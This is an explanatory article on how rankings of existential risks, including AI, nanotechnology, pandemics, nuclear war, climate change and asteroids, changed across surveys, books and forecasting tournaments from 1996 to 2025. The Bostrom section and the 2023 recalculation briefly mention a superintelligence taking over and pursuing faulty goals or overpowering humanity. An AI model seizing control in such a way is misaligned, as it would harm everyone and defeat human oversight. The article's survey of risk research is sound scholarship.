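# How rankings of existential risks changed from the 1990s to the 2020s

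## What a ranking of existential risks is and why it can change

An existential risk is one that would wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. Since the 1990s, philosophers, scientists and forecasters have tried to rank these risks by likelihood. The risks include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, climate change, artificial intelligence (AI) and molecular nanotechnology, which is hypothetical machinery that would build products with atomic precision. The rankings have changed a lot. Nanotechnology ranked at or near the top in the early 2000s and later almost disappeared, AI rose from one entry among several to first place, and climate change stayed low as a cause of extinction. Because nobody has observed a human extinction, the rankings depend heavily on judgment, which can change for reasons that have little to do with the danger itself.

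### Existential risk, extinction risk and global catastrophe

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he classified dangers by how many people they would affect and how severely, and reserved the new term for those that would annihilate humankind or permanently cripple it. A world war fought with conventional weapons did not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

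Extinction risk, the risk that no humans survive, is narrower than existential risk. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counted extinction as one of four kinds of existential risk. Humanity could also survive but never reach technological maturity (roughly, the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature), reach it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good shape and later ruin its prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the more concrete example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

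A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but that people may survive and recover from. Sources set different thresholds. On its web page *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, counted a disaster with 10 million deaths as a global catastrophe, although that is well under 1% of the world's population. It did not count one with 10,000 deaths, and it did not classify disasters between those two figures.

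Nuclear war can fall under any of these headings. If a war kills 99% of the world's people and the survivors rebuild over the following centuries, it is a global catastrophe. If the survivors never rebuild, and their descendants live at subsistence level for as long as humanity lasts, it is an existential catastrophe but not an extinction. If it kills everybody, it is both. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills 100%. He held that going from 99% to 100% is a much greater loss than going from peace to 99%, because it also takes away the rest of human history. Someone who ranks risks by how likely they are to cause extinction may therefore get a very different order from someone who ranks them by the number of deaths.

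Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the best current subjective estimate, so a risk can disappear simply because people learn more. Before the first atomic bomb test, for example, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, given what people knew at the time.

### The forms a ranking takes

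The simplest ranking is an author's ordered list. Bostrom's 2002 paper contains one, which he offered more as a starting point for discussion than as a firm claim. An author can also put a number on each risk, as the philosopher Toby Ord did in his book *The Precipice* (2020), and rank the risks by those numbers. Unlike a list, the numbers also show whether the first risk is rated slightly higher than the second or a hundred times higher.

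Surveys rank risks using the estimates of a group instead of a single author. In July 2008, participants at a conference in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire on the chances of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the median, or middle, answer for each disaster in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. They advised readers to treat the results with caution, partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

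Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, point out that combining a group's median answers to the parts of a question can give a very different figure from its median answer to the whole. In an invented example, three respondents give a technology a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of arriving, and a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, respectively, of killing everyone if it does. The median for each part is 50%, and multiplying the two medians gives 25%. But the respondents' own overall estimates are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

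In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities on the same questions, exchange their reasons and then revise their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes one that ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, and they were paid for persuading others. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

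How much opinion goes into such a number depends on the hazard. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Every source on AI was in that group. Asteroid estimates can be extrapolated from a record of past impacts, so a ranking that includes both hazards compares a number closer to a frequency with one closer to a hunch. Using a model doesn't eliminate the assessor's influence. Beard and colleagues mention two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza sets off a pandemic, which used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

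### Taking an estimate apart

A single percentage hides several judgments. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), write the probability that a given hazard causes extinction as a product of three: the chance that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, the chance that the catastrophe then outruns the response and becomes global, and the chance that the global catastrophe goes on to finish everyone. Several entries in the rankings are technologies that nobody had built when the assessors wrote. For those it helps to start one step earlier, with whether the hazard arises at all, and to let "terminal" cover permanent ruin as well as extinction:

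*risk = (chance that the hazard arises in the period) × (chance that it then causes a catastrophe) × (chance that the catastrophe is terminal)*

Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives, and such a catastrophe has a 50% chance of being terminal. The risk is 50% × 20% × 50% = 5%. If the engineering goes badly and the chance of arrival drops to 5%, the risk falls to 5% × 20% × 50% = 0.5%, though nobody has changed their mind about how dangerous the technology would be. A tenfold cut in either of the other two factors would also have given 0.5%, so a reader who sees only the totals cannot tell which factor changed.

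The 2008 survey gives a rough view of the later factors, because Sandberg and Bostrom asked about disasters of three sizes. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for a million deaths shows about how often respondents expected a large disaster of each kind to end in extinction. (It is only a rough guide, given how medians behave.)

| Hazard, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 million dead |
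|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1 in 1,200 |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 30 |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 1 in 15 |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 1 in 5 |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 in 2 |

Respondents thought a deadly natural pandemic was quite likely, but that humanity would almost certainly survive it. They thought a disaster from superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field) was much less likely, but about as likely as not to cause human extinction if it happened. A good deal of the doubt about the older threats is also about whether they would cause extinction. The literature review *Extinction of the human species* says there is ample reason to prevent nuclear war and pandemics, but finds it unclear how plausible either is as a cause of extinction.

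Because rank is relative, a risk can also rise in the ranking even if none of its own factors change. If another risk stays at 3% while the risk from the imaginary technology falls from 5% to 0.5%, the other risk moves from second place to first. One should therefore check whether a risk that rose in the ranking has actually grown before asking why it grew.

A ranking can also stay the same when judgments about the risks change. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024, Ord judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen since his book and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. He gave no new figures because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. The book had put both risks at 1 in 1,000, so they remained tied in the published figures.

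### Changed risks and changed knowledge

In his talk, Ord also distinguishes two reasons an estimate can change. People's actions can raise or lower the risk itself, or people can discover that it was higher or lower all along, in which case the change is "not causal, but evidential". Both kinds of change justify a lower estimate of climate risk today. Efforts to limit emissions have lowered the risk by putting the world on a lower emissions path than it would otherwise have followed. Climate scientists have also narrowed the range for how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide, which makes extreme warming look less likely even though the planet's sensitivity has not changed.

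Beard and colleagues point out that assessing a risk can change it. If a high estimate frightens governments into reducing the risk, that estimate and a later, lower one may both have been right when they were made.

### Three possible drivers and their traces

When an estimate or a rank has moved, there are three main suspects: evidence, the course of technology, and the focus of the assessors.

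Evidence here means findings about how a hazard works or how often it occurs, such as a survey of asteroid orbits or a better measurement of the climate. If evidence changed a ranking, one should be able to name and date the finding. Estimates should then shift in the direction it supports, and the assessors should cite it as their reason. People who disagree about much else should revise their estimates in the same direction.

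The course of technology means whether the machines and techniques behind a risk come nearer, stall, or turn out differently from what people expected. It most clearly affects the chance that the hazard arises. Forecasts of arrival dates should shift, alongside working products or abandoned programmes, while opinions about how dangerous the technology would be *if built* stay roughly the same. The effect should also depend on the time horizon. A delay from 2060 to 2150 removes most of the risk from an estimate for this century but hardly changes an estimate with no end date. The effects of technology and evidence can be hard to separate. A laboratory that builds a more powerful system changes the risk, in Ord's terms, whereas decades of failed attempts mainly teach people that the technology was harder to build than they had thought.

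A ranking can change because different people make it or because the people making it turn their attention to different risks. If this explains the changes, different groups should give different answers to the same question on the same date, and rankings should shift when a group's membership does. A risk may also drop off the lists without anyone having published a reason.

The 2022 tournament comes close to testing this directly, because both groups answered the same questions at the same date. The median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, the widest gap between the groups in percentage points. About 42% of the experts, against 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good and takes a strong interest in existential risk. The movement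 may not have caused the higher estimates, since people already alarmed about extinction have a reason to attend its meetups. The experts also gave a higher estimate for nuclear war, 0.55% against 0.074%, and the ratio between the two groups' estimates was nearly as large as it was for AI. Both groups ranked AI above nuclear war, so on these two risks they differed in their general level of alarm but agreed on the order.

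Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion. This would be puzzling, they write, if the participants were methodically weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for confirmation of their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Some participants blamed the format, in which near-strangers exchanged slow written comments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did equally well overall on 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

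One way to study such changes is to ask the same people the same question some years apart. Beard and colleagues discuss a study of sea-level rise that did this after two years, without letting the experts look up their first answers. When an answer changes, it is hard to tell whether the expert learned something or was partly guessing both times. The reasons that assessors wrote down at the time are therefore often better evidence than the numbers.

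### When the question changes

A ranking may also change because the question changed, even if nobody's view did. In the 2008 survey, a natural pandemic ranked second of eight hazards as a cause of a million deaths, but seventh as a cause of extinction. Superintelligent AI ranked seventh for a million deaths and joint first for extinction. The same respondents answered both questions at the same conference, and only the threshold differed.

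Wording can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of small probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million. It is not known how much experts' estimates would change if they were asked in the same way. A shift caused by how a question is asked disappears when one compares answers to the same question, so it is easy to recognise where the records allow that comparison.

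Published estimates often can't be compared directly because they differ in what they count and in the years they cover. Ord's figures are for existential risk over a hundred years, while those of the 2008 survey are for extinction before 2100. The philosopher John Leslie's 1996 estimate of 30% spans five centuries. The encyclopedia article *Global catastrophic risk* converts it to around 9% per century, although a constant risk of just under 7% per century is enough to produce 30% over five centuries.

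## The published rankings from 1996 to 2026

### From Leslie to Bostrom

Two early books each give an overall figure but don't rank the separate risks. In *The End of the World* (1996), John Leslie considered many threats, from nuclear war and disease to asteroids, nanotechnology and computers, and put the chance of extinction within five centuries at 30%. His figure may partly reflect the "doomsday argument", which he also defended. It treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. A person is more likely to turn up this early in history if few people come later, so we should expect extinction sooner than the hazards alone suggest. (Bostrom has argued that the conditions for applying the argument to humanity don't hold.) In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than an even chance of lasting until 2100. A civilisation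 can collapse and leave billions of survivors, so Rees may have been no gloomier than Leslie about extinction.

Bostrom's 2002 paper came out between the two books, and it did contain a ranking. Under the heading "bangs", meaning sudden disasters that end all intelligent life originating on Earth, Bostrom listed eleven scenarios, roughly from the most to the least probable:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
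2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity turns out to be living
4. A badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered pathogen
6. An accident with self-replicating nanotechnology ("grey goo")
7. Something unforeseen
8. A disaster caused by physics experiments
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. An asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom offered the order only as a basis for discussion and attached no probabilities to the individual scenarios. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25%, but gave no time frame. He also left out some hazards, including supervolcanoes, supernovae and the loss of biodiversity, because they seemed too unlikely to kill everyone.

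AI's fourth place is only among the bangs, one of four classes of existential risk in the paper. AI also appears among the "shrieks", in which an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a sliver of what was possible and desirable. In one shriek, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and pursues its faulty goals. In another, somebody copies a human mind into a computer, where it improves itself until it can overpower everyone else. In a third, a small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on the world. Bostrom thought the shrieks had "substantial probability" but didn't compare them with the bangs, so the paper doesn't show where AI would have ranked in a single list of all existential risks.

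### The 2008 survey

Six years later, participants at the Oxford conference estimated the probability of human extinction before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom report these medians: 5% each for nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI, 4% for all wars together, 2% for the biggest engineered pandemic, 1% for all nuclear wars, 0.5% for the biggest nanotechnology accident, 0.05% for the biggest natural pandemic and 0.03% for nuclear terrorism. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

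Some of these categories overlap, since nuclear wars are also wars and a war fought with nanotechnology weapons could count under two headings. The survey had no questions about climate change or asteroids. Respondents could write in further risks, and several added climate disasters, a totalitarian world government or an ecological crunch, but the survey has no probabilities for these. The absence of climate change from the 2008 ranking therefore doesn't mean that respondents gave it a low estimate.

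Besides the omitted blanks, Sandberg and Bostrom warned of several likely biases in the answers given. One is unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher probability when its parts are listed than when it is included in a broad category. A form that lists nanotechnology weapons and accidents separately could therefore raise the apparent risk from nanotechnology. Another is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge things more likely when examples come easily to mind.

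According to *The End of Humanity*, *Reason* magazine's report from the conference, speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism conceded that neither would cause human extinction. Speakers on AI and molecular manufacturing presented their subjects as threats that could end or permanently enslave humanity. The survey's medians match this order, with 5% each for AI and nanotechnology weapons and 1% for nuclear war. The talks may have shaped the answers, or the Oxford conference may have attracted people who already held these views.

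### Lists and estimates from 2014 to 2020

Sandberg, who co-wrote the survey, later published a list with a different order. *The five biggest threats to human existence* (Sandberg, 2014) lists nuclear war first, followed by a bioengineered pandemic, superintelligence, nanotechnology and "unknown unknowns". He gave no probabilities of extinction and stressed that the list was not final, but he put nuclear war first deliberately, calling it the biggest threat to humanity's continued existence.

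His reasoning for that place mixes the risk of nuclear war with the risk of extinction. He assumed one crisis on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis every 69 years, each with a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, which gives a risk of about 1 in 200 a year. He then compared this with the much lower background rate at which mammal species die out, roughly one in a million a year. But Sandberg himself wrote that a full-scale nuclear war would not be an existential catastrophe unless it brought on a severe nuclear winter. He was less sure of the size of the danger from superintelligence than from any other entry, calling it the risk most likely to prove either massive or "just a mirage". He left off climate change because he thought it unlikely to make the whole planet uninhabitable, and meteors because he thought them too improbable.

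A year later, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) published an unranked list in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation. They gathered candidates from the academic literature and from the priorities of organisations that work on global threats, then took the list to two workshops, one with risk experts in Oxford and one with people from finance in London. The workshops removed nothing and added one risk, the collapse of the global economic and social system. To qualify, a risk had to be able to end human life or bring down civilisation permanently, possibly through a chain of later events, and people had to be able to do something about it. The second condition excluded nearby gamma-ray bursts.

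Pamlin and Armstrong sorted the twelve risks by origin:

- **Current:** extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemic, global system collapse
- **From outside human control:** major asteroid impact, supervolcano
- **Emerging:** synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI, unknown consequences
- **Global policy:** future bad global governance

The 2015 report also gives rough probabilities over 100 years (200 for climate change), which its authors called placeholders until better work was done. For an outcome with no recovery, the probabilities run from 0.00003% to an entry given only as a range, 0–10%. Several risks have no figure. The report is better evidence of which risks its authors took seriously than of how they ordered them. Nanotechnology was still on the list, as a means of making weapons quickly and cheaply.

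In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years. He put AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. He put the total risk at 1 in 6, with AI making up more than half. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could reverse the order of AI and engineered pandemics, but both would still rank above nuclear war.

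Ord's table doesn't list nanotechnology separately. He included it in "other anthropogenic risks", along with permanent dystopias, hostile aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments, and gave the whole group a 1 in 50 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. His estimate for nanotechnology alone could therefore have been at most a fifth of his estimate for AI. But his estimate for the group was twenty times his estimate for nuclear war, so the lack of a separate entry doesn't prove that he thought the danger from nanotechnology negligible.

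Also in 2020, the research group Convergence Analysis published a database of every numerical estimate of existential risk that its compiler could find, many of them from the appendix to Beard and colleagues' review. The compiler worried that readers relied on very few sources. He suspected that most people in the field had seen the figures from the 2008 survey and that some had made career decisions partly because of them, although the survey was informal and its respondents had no prior training in giving accurate probabilities. He expected Ord's numbers to take over that role for the next dozen years. People who see one estimate first tend to stay close to it when they make their own, and others may then mistake the resulting agreement for independent support. He therefore offered a blank copy of the spreadsheet so that readers could write down their own figures before seeing anyone else's.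 He also noted that the people who estimate existential risks are usually those who worry about them, a selection effect that the database can't correct.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology, as well as generalists in existential risk. Participants forecast alone at first and then in teams, and each team wrote up the best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones. "Extinction" included any fall in the world's population below 5,000, and a "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

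The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict one another's answers and earn more for accuracy. Hadshar, in an account written with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the people who did best at this gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole, and the five best-scoring AI specialists put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI specialists. It is unknown whether skill at predicting other people's opinions carries over to predicting the future. Superforecasters also had an advantage, since they are a fairly small social group and were better than the experts at predicting one another.

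The table below shows the median for each risk up to 2100. The specialists are AI experts in the first row, nuclear experts in the second, and biology experts in both pathogen rows. The last row gives the median for experts overall.

| Hazard | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
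| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The AI and nuclear specialists' estimates put AI first for both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* points out that the superforecasters and nuclear specialists were much further apart on extinction than on catastrophe, perhaps because they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

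The pathogen figures are the weakest in the table. The institute's funders feared that written discussion might spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers asked these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 14 biology specialists answered the first survey but only 7 answered the second, which produced the published medians. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens fell roughly tenfold, while the specialists' estimate rose slightly. Part of any change may be due to who stayed, because so many people did not answer the second survey.

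Williams also writes that every group in the tournament considered biological risk the least likely of the three human-made threats to cause extinction. The specialists' medians don't fit that claim, because the biologists' 1% for engineered pathogens is higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55% for their own field. But the first figure comes from seven biologists and the second from thirteen nuclear experts, so the medians don't show how either group would have ranked the two risks.

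Williams compares the biological estimates with earlier ones, and they do not rise or fall steadily over time. The 2008 survey's two pandemic medians add up to 2.05%. Pamlin and Armstrong's figure was 0.01%, Ord's 3.3%, the tournament specialists' about 1% and the superforecasters' 0.012%. These works measured slightly different outcomes, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than three hundredfold. The estimates seem to depend more on the assessor than on the date.

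The superforecasters' figure for AI was low partly because they doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey, 78 of them gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Their median rose to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. The specialists who answered went from 2% to 6%. The two groups therefore still disagreed widely about how dangerous the technology would be, even when both assumed it would arrive.

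The organisers also asked how participants would spend money and researchers' time on reducing the risks. Both groups, including superforecasters who thought nuclear catastrophe more likely, gave AI the largest share on nearly every question. The exception was a question about dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the risks, where superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear risk in the final survey. Someone may therefore rank AI first for additional funding without believing it is the most likely catastrophe.

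Karger and colleagues published the tournament's results in a journal in 2025, but the forecasts date from no later than 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They therefore don't show what the same people later thought of AI. Some later studies examined a single hazard more closely. In *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Neither study ranks hazards against each other, and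 the epidemic question concerns a disaster far smaller than extinction.

### Setting 2023 forecasts beside the 2008 survey

In 2023, an analyst tried to measure the change since the Oxford survey directly by recalculating the risks from forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities into a community forecast. For each hazard, the analyst took the community's probabilities that it would kill at least 10% and at least 95% of people this century, and filled in the values between them. This gave a probability for each of three bands of population loss. The analyst then multiplied each probability by the chance that a loss of that size would end in extinction, and added up the results.

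For AI, the forecasts gave a 7.2% chance of a loss above 95%, and the analyst put the chance of extinction after such a loss at about 39%. Multiplying the two gives 2.8%, and smaller disasters raise the total to 2.84%. The analyst also converted the 2008 survey's estimates to the forecasts' shorter period by assuming the same risk every year, which lowered the survey's 5% to 4.3%.

| Cause of extinction, 2023–2100 | 2008 survey, adjusted | 2023 recalculation | Change |
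|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.3% | 2.84% | −34% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.3% | 0.245% | −94% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.72% | 0.22% | −87% |
| Nuclear war | 0.86% | 0.30% | −65% |
| All causes | 16.5% | 4.26% | −74% |

Every estimate fell. AI moved from joint first to a clear first because it fell least, and nanotechnology fell most.

It is hard to say how much of this is a change of mind, since no individual is known to have answered both times. The participants in 2008 had come to a conference on global catastrophes, whereas anyone can forecast on Metaculus. The survey also asked for the probability of extinction directly, while the recalculation derived it from other forecasts and from guesses about whether survivors would die out. These were one researcher's best guesses about recovery after a collapse, which the analyst weighted by further guesses about damaged infrastructure and climate.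 That step is especially doubtful for AI because, unlike survivors of a nuclear war, survivors of an attack by a hostile superintelligence might still face the original threat.

The forecasts were also inconsistent with one another. They implied a 7.2% chance that AI would kill more than 95% of people, but only a 4.2% chance that any cause would. The analyst got the 4.26% total in the table by combining the separate hazards as if they were independent. Calculating the total from the forecasts for catastrophes of any kind instead gave 1.77%, less than the figure for AI alone.

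Leaving out the recovery step shows how much the guesses matter. The raw chance of losing more than 95% of people was 7.2% for AI, 0.86% for engineered pathogens, 0.42% for nanotechnology, 0.38% for nuclear war and 0.016% for climate change. AI therefore already led in the forecasts, but the recovery step changed the order just below it. Nuclear war moved from fourth in the raw figures to second in the final ones, and pathogens moved the other way. The recalculation is decent evidence that people who make such forecasts had come to see AI as a much greater risk than nanotechnology, but poor evidence about which risk came second.

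### What the record shows

In the table below, the ranks for Bostrom and the 2008 survey count every entry. The ranks from Ord onwards leave out catch-all entries such as "other" and "unforeseen".

| Source | Assessors | Question and horizon | Nanotechnology | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | One philosopher | Human extinction, 500 years | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
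| Bostrom, 2002 | One philosopher | Sudden end of intelligent life, no date | 1st (accident: 6th) | 4th | 5th | 2nd | 11th |
| Rees, 2003 | One astronomer | End of present civilisation, to 2100 | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Conference participants | Human extinction, to 2100 | Joint 1st (accident: 6th) | Joint 1st | 4th | 5th | Not asked |
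| Sandberg, 2014 | One researcher | Biggest threats to existence, no date | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | Left off |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Two authors, with workshops | Extinction or permanent collapse, 100 years (climate: 200) | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe, 100 years | Within "other" | 1st | 2nd | Joint 3rd | Joint 3rd |
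| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Human extinction, to 2100 | No figure | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | No figure |
| Tournament, 2022 | Specialists in each risk | Human extinction, to 2100 | No figure | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | No figure |
| Recalculation, 2023 | Metaculus users and one analyst | Human extinction, to 2100 | 3rd | 1st | 4th | 2nd | 5th |

AI is first in every row from 2020 on, and no other risk is ranked as consistently. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics switch order from row to row, even between two groups in the same tournament. Climate change is ranked in only three rows, and its highest position is a tie with nuclear war in Ord's. Nanotechnology is mostly left out of the later rows rather than ranked low, and it is third in the one late row that gives it a number.

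The best comparison across time is between the 2008 survey's respondents and the tournament's specialists, since both groups had an interest in the subject and estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. The estimates fell from 5% to 3% for AI, from 2% to 1% for engineered pandemics, from 1% to 0.55% for nuclear war and from 0.05% to 0.01% for natural pandemics, and their order stayed the same. AI had tied with nanotechnology for first place in 2008 but ranked first alone in 2022 because the tournament didn't ask about nanotechnology, though some of its teams mentioned nanobots as a way an AI might kill people. The comparison is imperfect because the later estimates cover a period 14 years shorter, the tournament counted a few thousand survivors as extinction, and the groups of specialists were small. Still, these two rows provide no evidence that assessors as a group thought extinction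 from AI was more likely in 2022 than in 2008.

Ord's figures and the tournament's are harder to compare, because his estimates cover permanent ruin as well as extinction and run some twenty years longer. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, though not on their size. Both do put nuclear risk about ten times higher than natural risk, but they disagree on the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk, which is 100 to 1 for Ord and about 5 to 1 for the superforecasters. Their estimates for nuclear war are close, at 0.1% and 0.074%. They differ widely on AI and engineered pathogens, for which there is no record of disasters near the required scale.

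Leslie's estimate covers five centuries and Ord's covers one. Converting either to another period normally means assuming a constant yearly risk, but the tournament gives a reason to doubt that assessors think that way. If the experts' 6% risk of extinction by 2100 continued at the same yearly rate, extinction would become more likely than not by about the year 2900. Williams reports that when the experts were asked for that year directly, their median answer was 6261. The superforecasters' 1% would imply about 7400, but their median answer was 15,000. Medians of different questions need not be consistent, but both groups' answers make more sense if they expect the risk to be concentrated in the near future. Spreading a long-range estimate evenly over the centuries would then make this century look safer than the assessor believed.

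The rows are also not independent of one another. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, and Sandberg, Armstrong and Ord worked there. Excluding Rees's book, the table has five entries from 2002 to 2020, and at least one of these four people wrote or co-wrote each entry, including the report by Sandberg and Bostrom on a survey from the institute's own conference. Any agreement among those five entries is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent sources would be.

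## Asteroid impacts and nuclear war: the older threats

Scientists feared asteroid impacts and nuclear war long before anyone ranked existential risks, and most later lists place both below AI. Counting asteroids has largely settled how much risk they pose, but counting warheads has settled much less about nuclear war, because it can't establish how likely a war is or how many people would survive one.

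### Asteroids in the 1990s

In 1980 a team of scientists argued that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs, and astronomers began to ask how often something similar might happen. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) reports that by the end of 1992 astronomers had catalogued only 163 asteroids whose orbits cross the Earth's, and knew of fewer than 10% of those a kilometre wide.

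Morrison and his co-authors therefore worked from averages. They estimated the rate of impacts from craters on the Moon, and defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity. An object somewhat over 1.5 km wide could do this wherever it hit. It would throw enough fine dust into the stratosphere to cool the surface by a few degrees for months. Harvests would fail, and few countries store a year's worth of food.

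Impacts of that size or larger happen about once in 500,000 years. If each kills 1.5 billion people, the long-run average is 3,000 deaths a year. A person's lifetime chance of dying in an impact, including tsunamis from smaller ones, is about 1 in 20,000. Nobody knew exactly how large an impact had to be to cause a global catastrophe, so the paper gave a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000.

Chapman and Morrison published a parallel analysis in *Nature* in 1994, and newspapers reported it. Ball told readers in *Beware bolts from the blue* that they were as likely to die in an impact as in an aeroplane crash. The comparison is correct as an average, but it is strange because plane crashes kill people every year, whereas nearly all the deaths in the asteroid figure come from a single disaster that may not happen for hundreds of thousands of years.

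In July 1994 at least 21 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left scars visible for months. Landis, Johnson and Fast, in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, credit the collision with much of the impetus for NASA's search. The attention it drew to impacts helped to pay for the measurements, but the collision itself had little effect on the estimated danger to the Earth. Morrison and colleagues note that the impact rates scientists estimated at a NASA workshop in 1981 were not very different from those of 1993.

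### The survey and the residual risk

A NASA report had already proposed a network of six new telescopes, at a cost of about $50 million plus $10 million to $15 million a year to run them, but nobody built it. In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and the agency did so largely by refitting old, little-used telescopes. According to Landis and colleagues, it met the goal at the end of 2010, about two years late. By August 2025, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), astronomers had found 874 asteroids of this size, roughly 95% of the expected total, and expected to find about 50 more.

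The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) explains that every asteroid is already on a path that either will or won't meet the Earth in a given period, apart from small disturbances, so its probability of impact is really 1 or 0. Until astronomers find an asteroid, though, they have to treat it as a random draw from all the orbits such an object might have. Once they have worked out its orbit, they no longer have to count it among the undiscovered objects, whose risk the council calls the "residual risk". Surveying doesn't change the asteroids' paths, and the council compares it to looking both ways before crossing a street, which has no effect on the cars.

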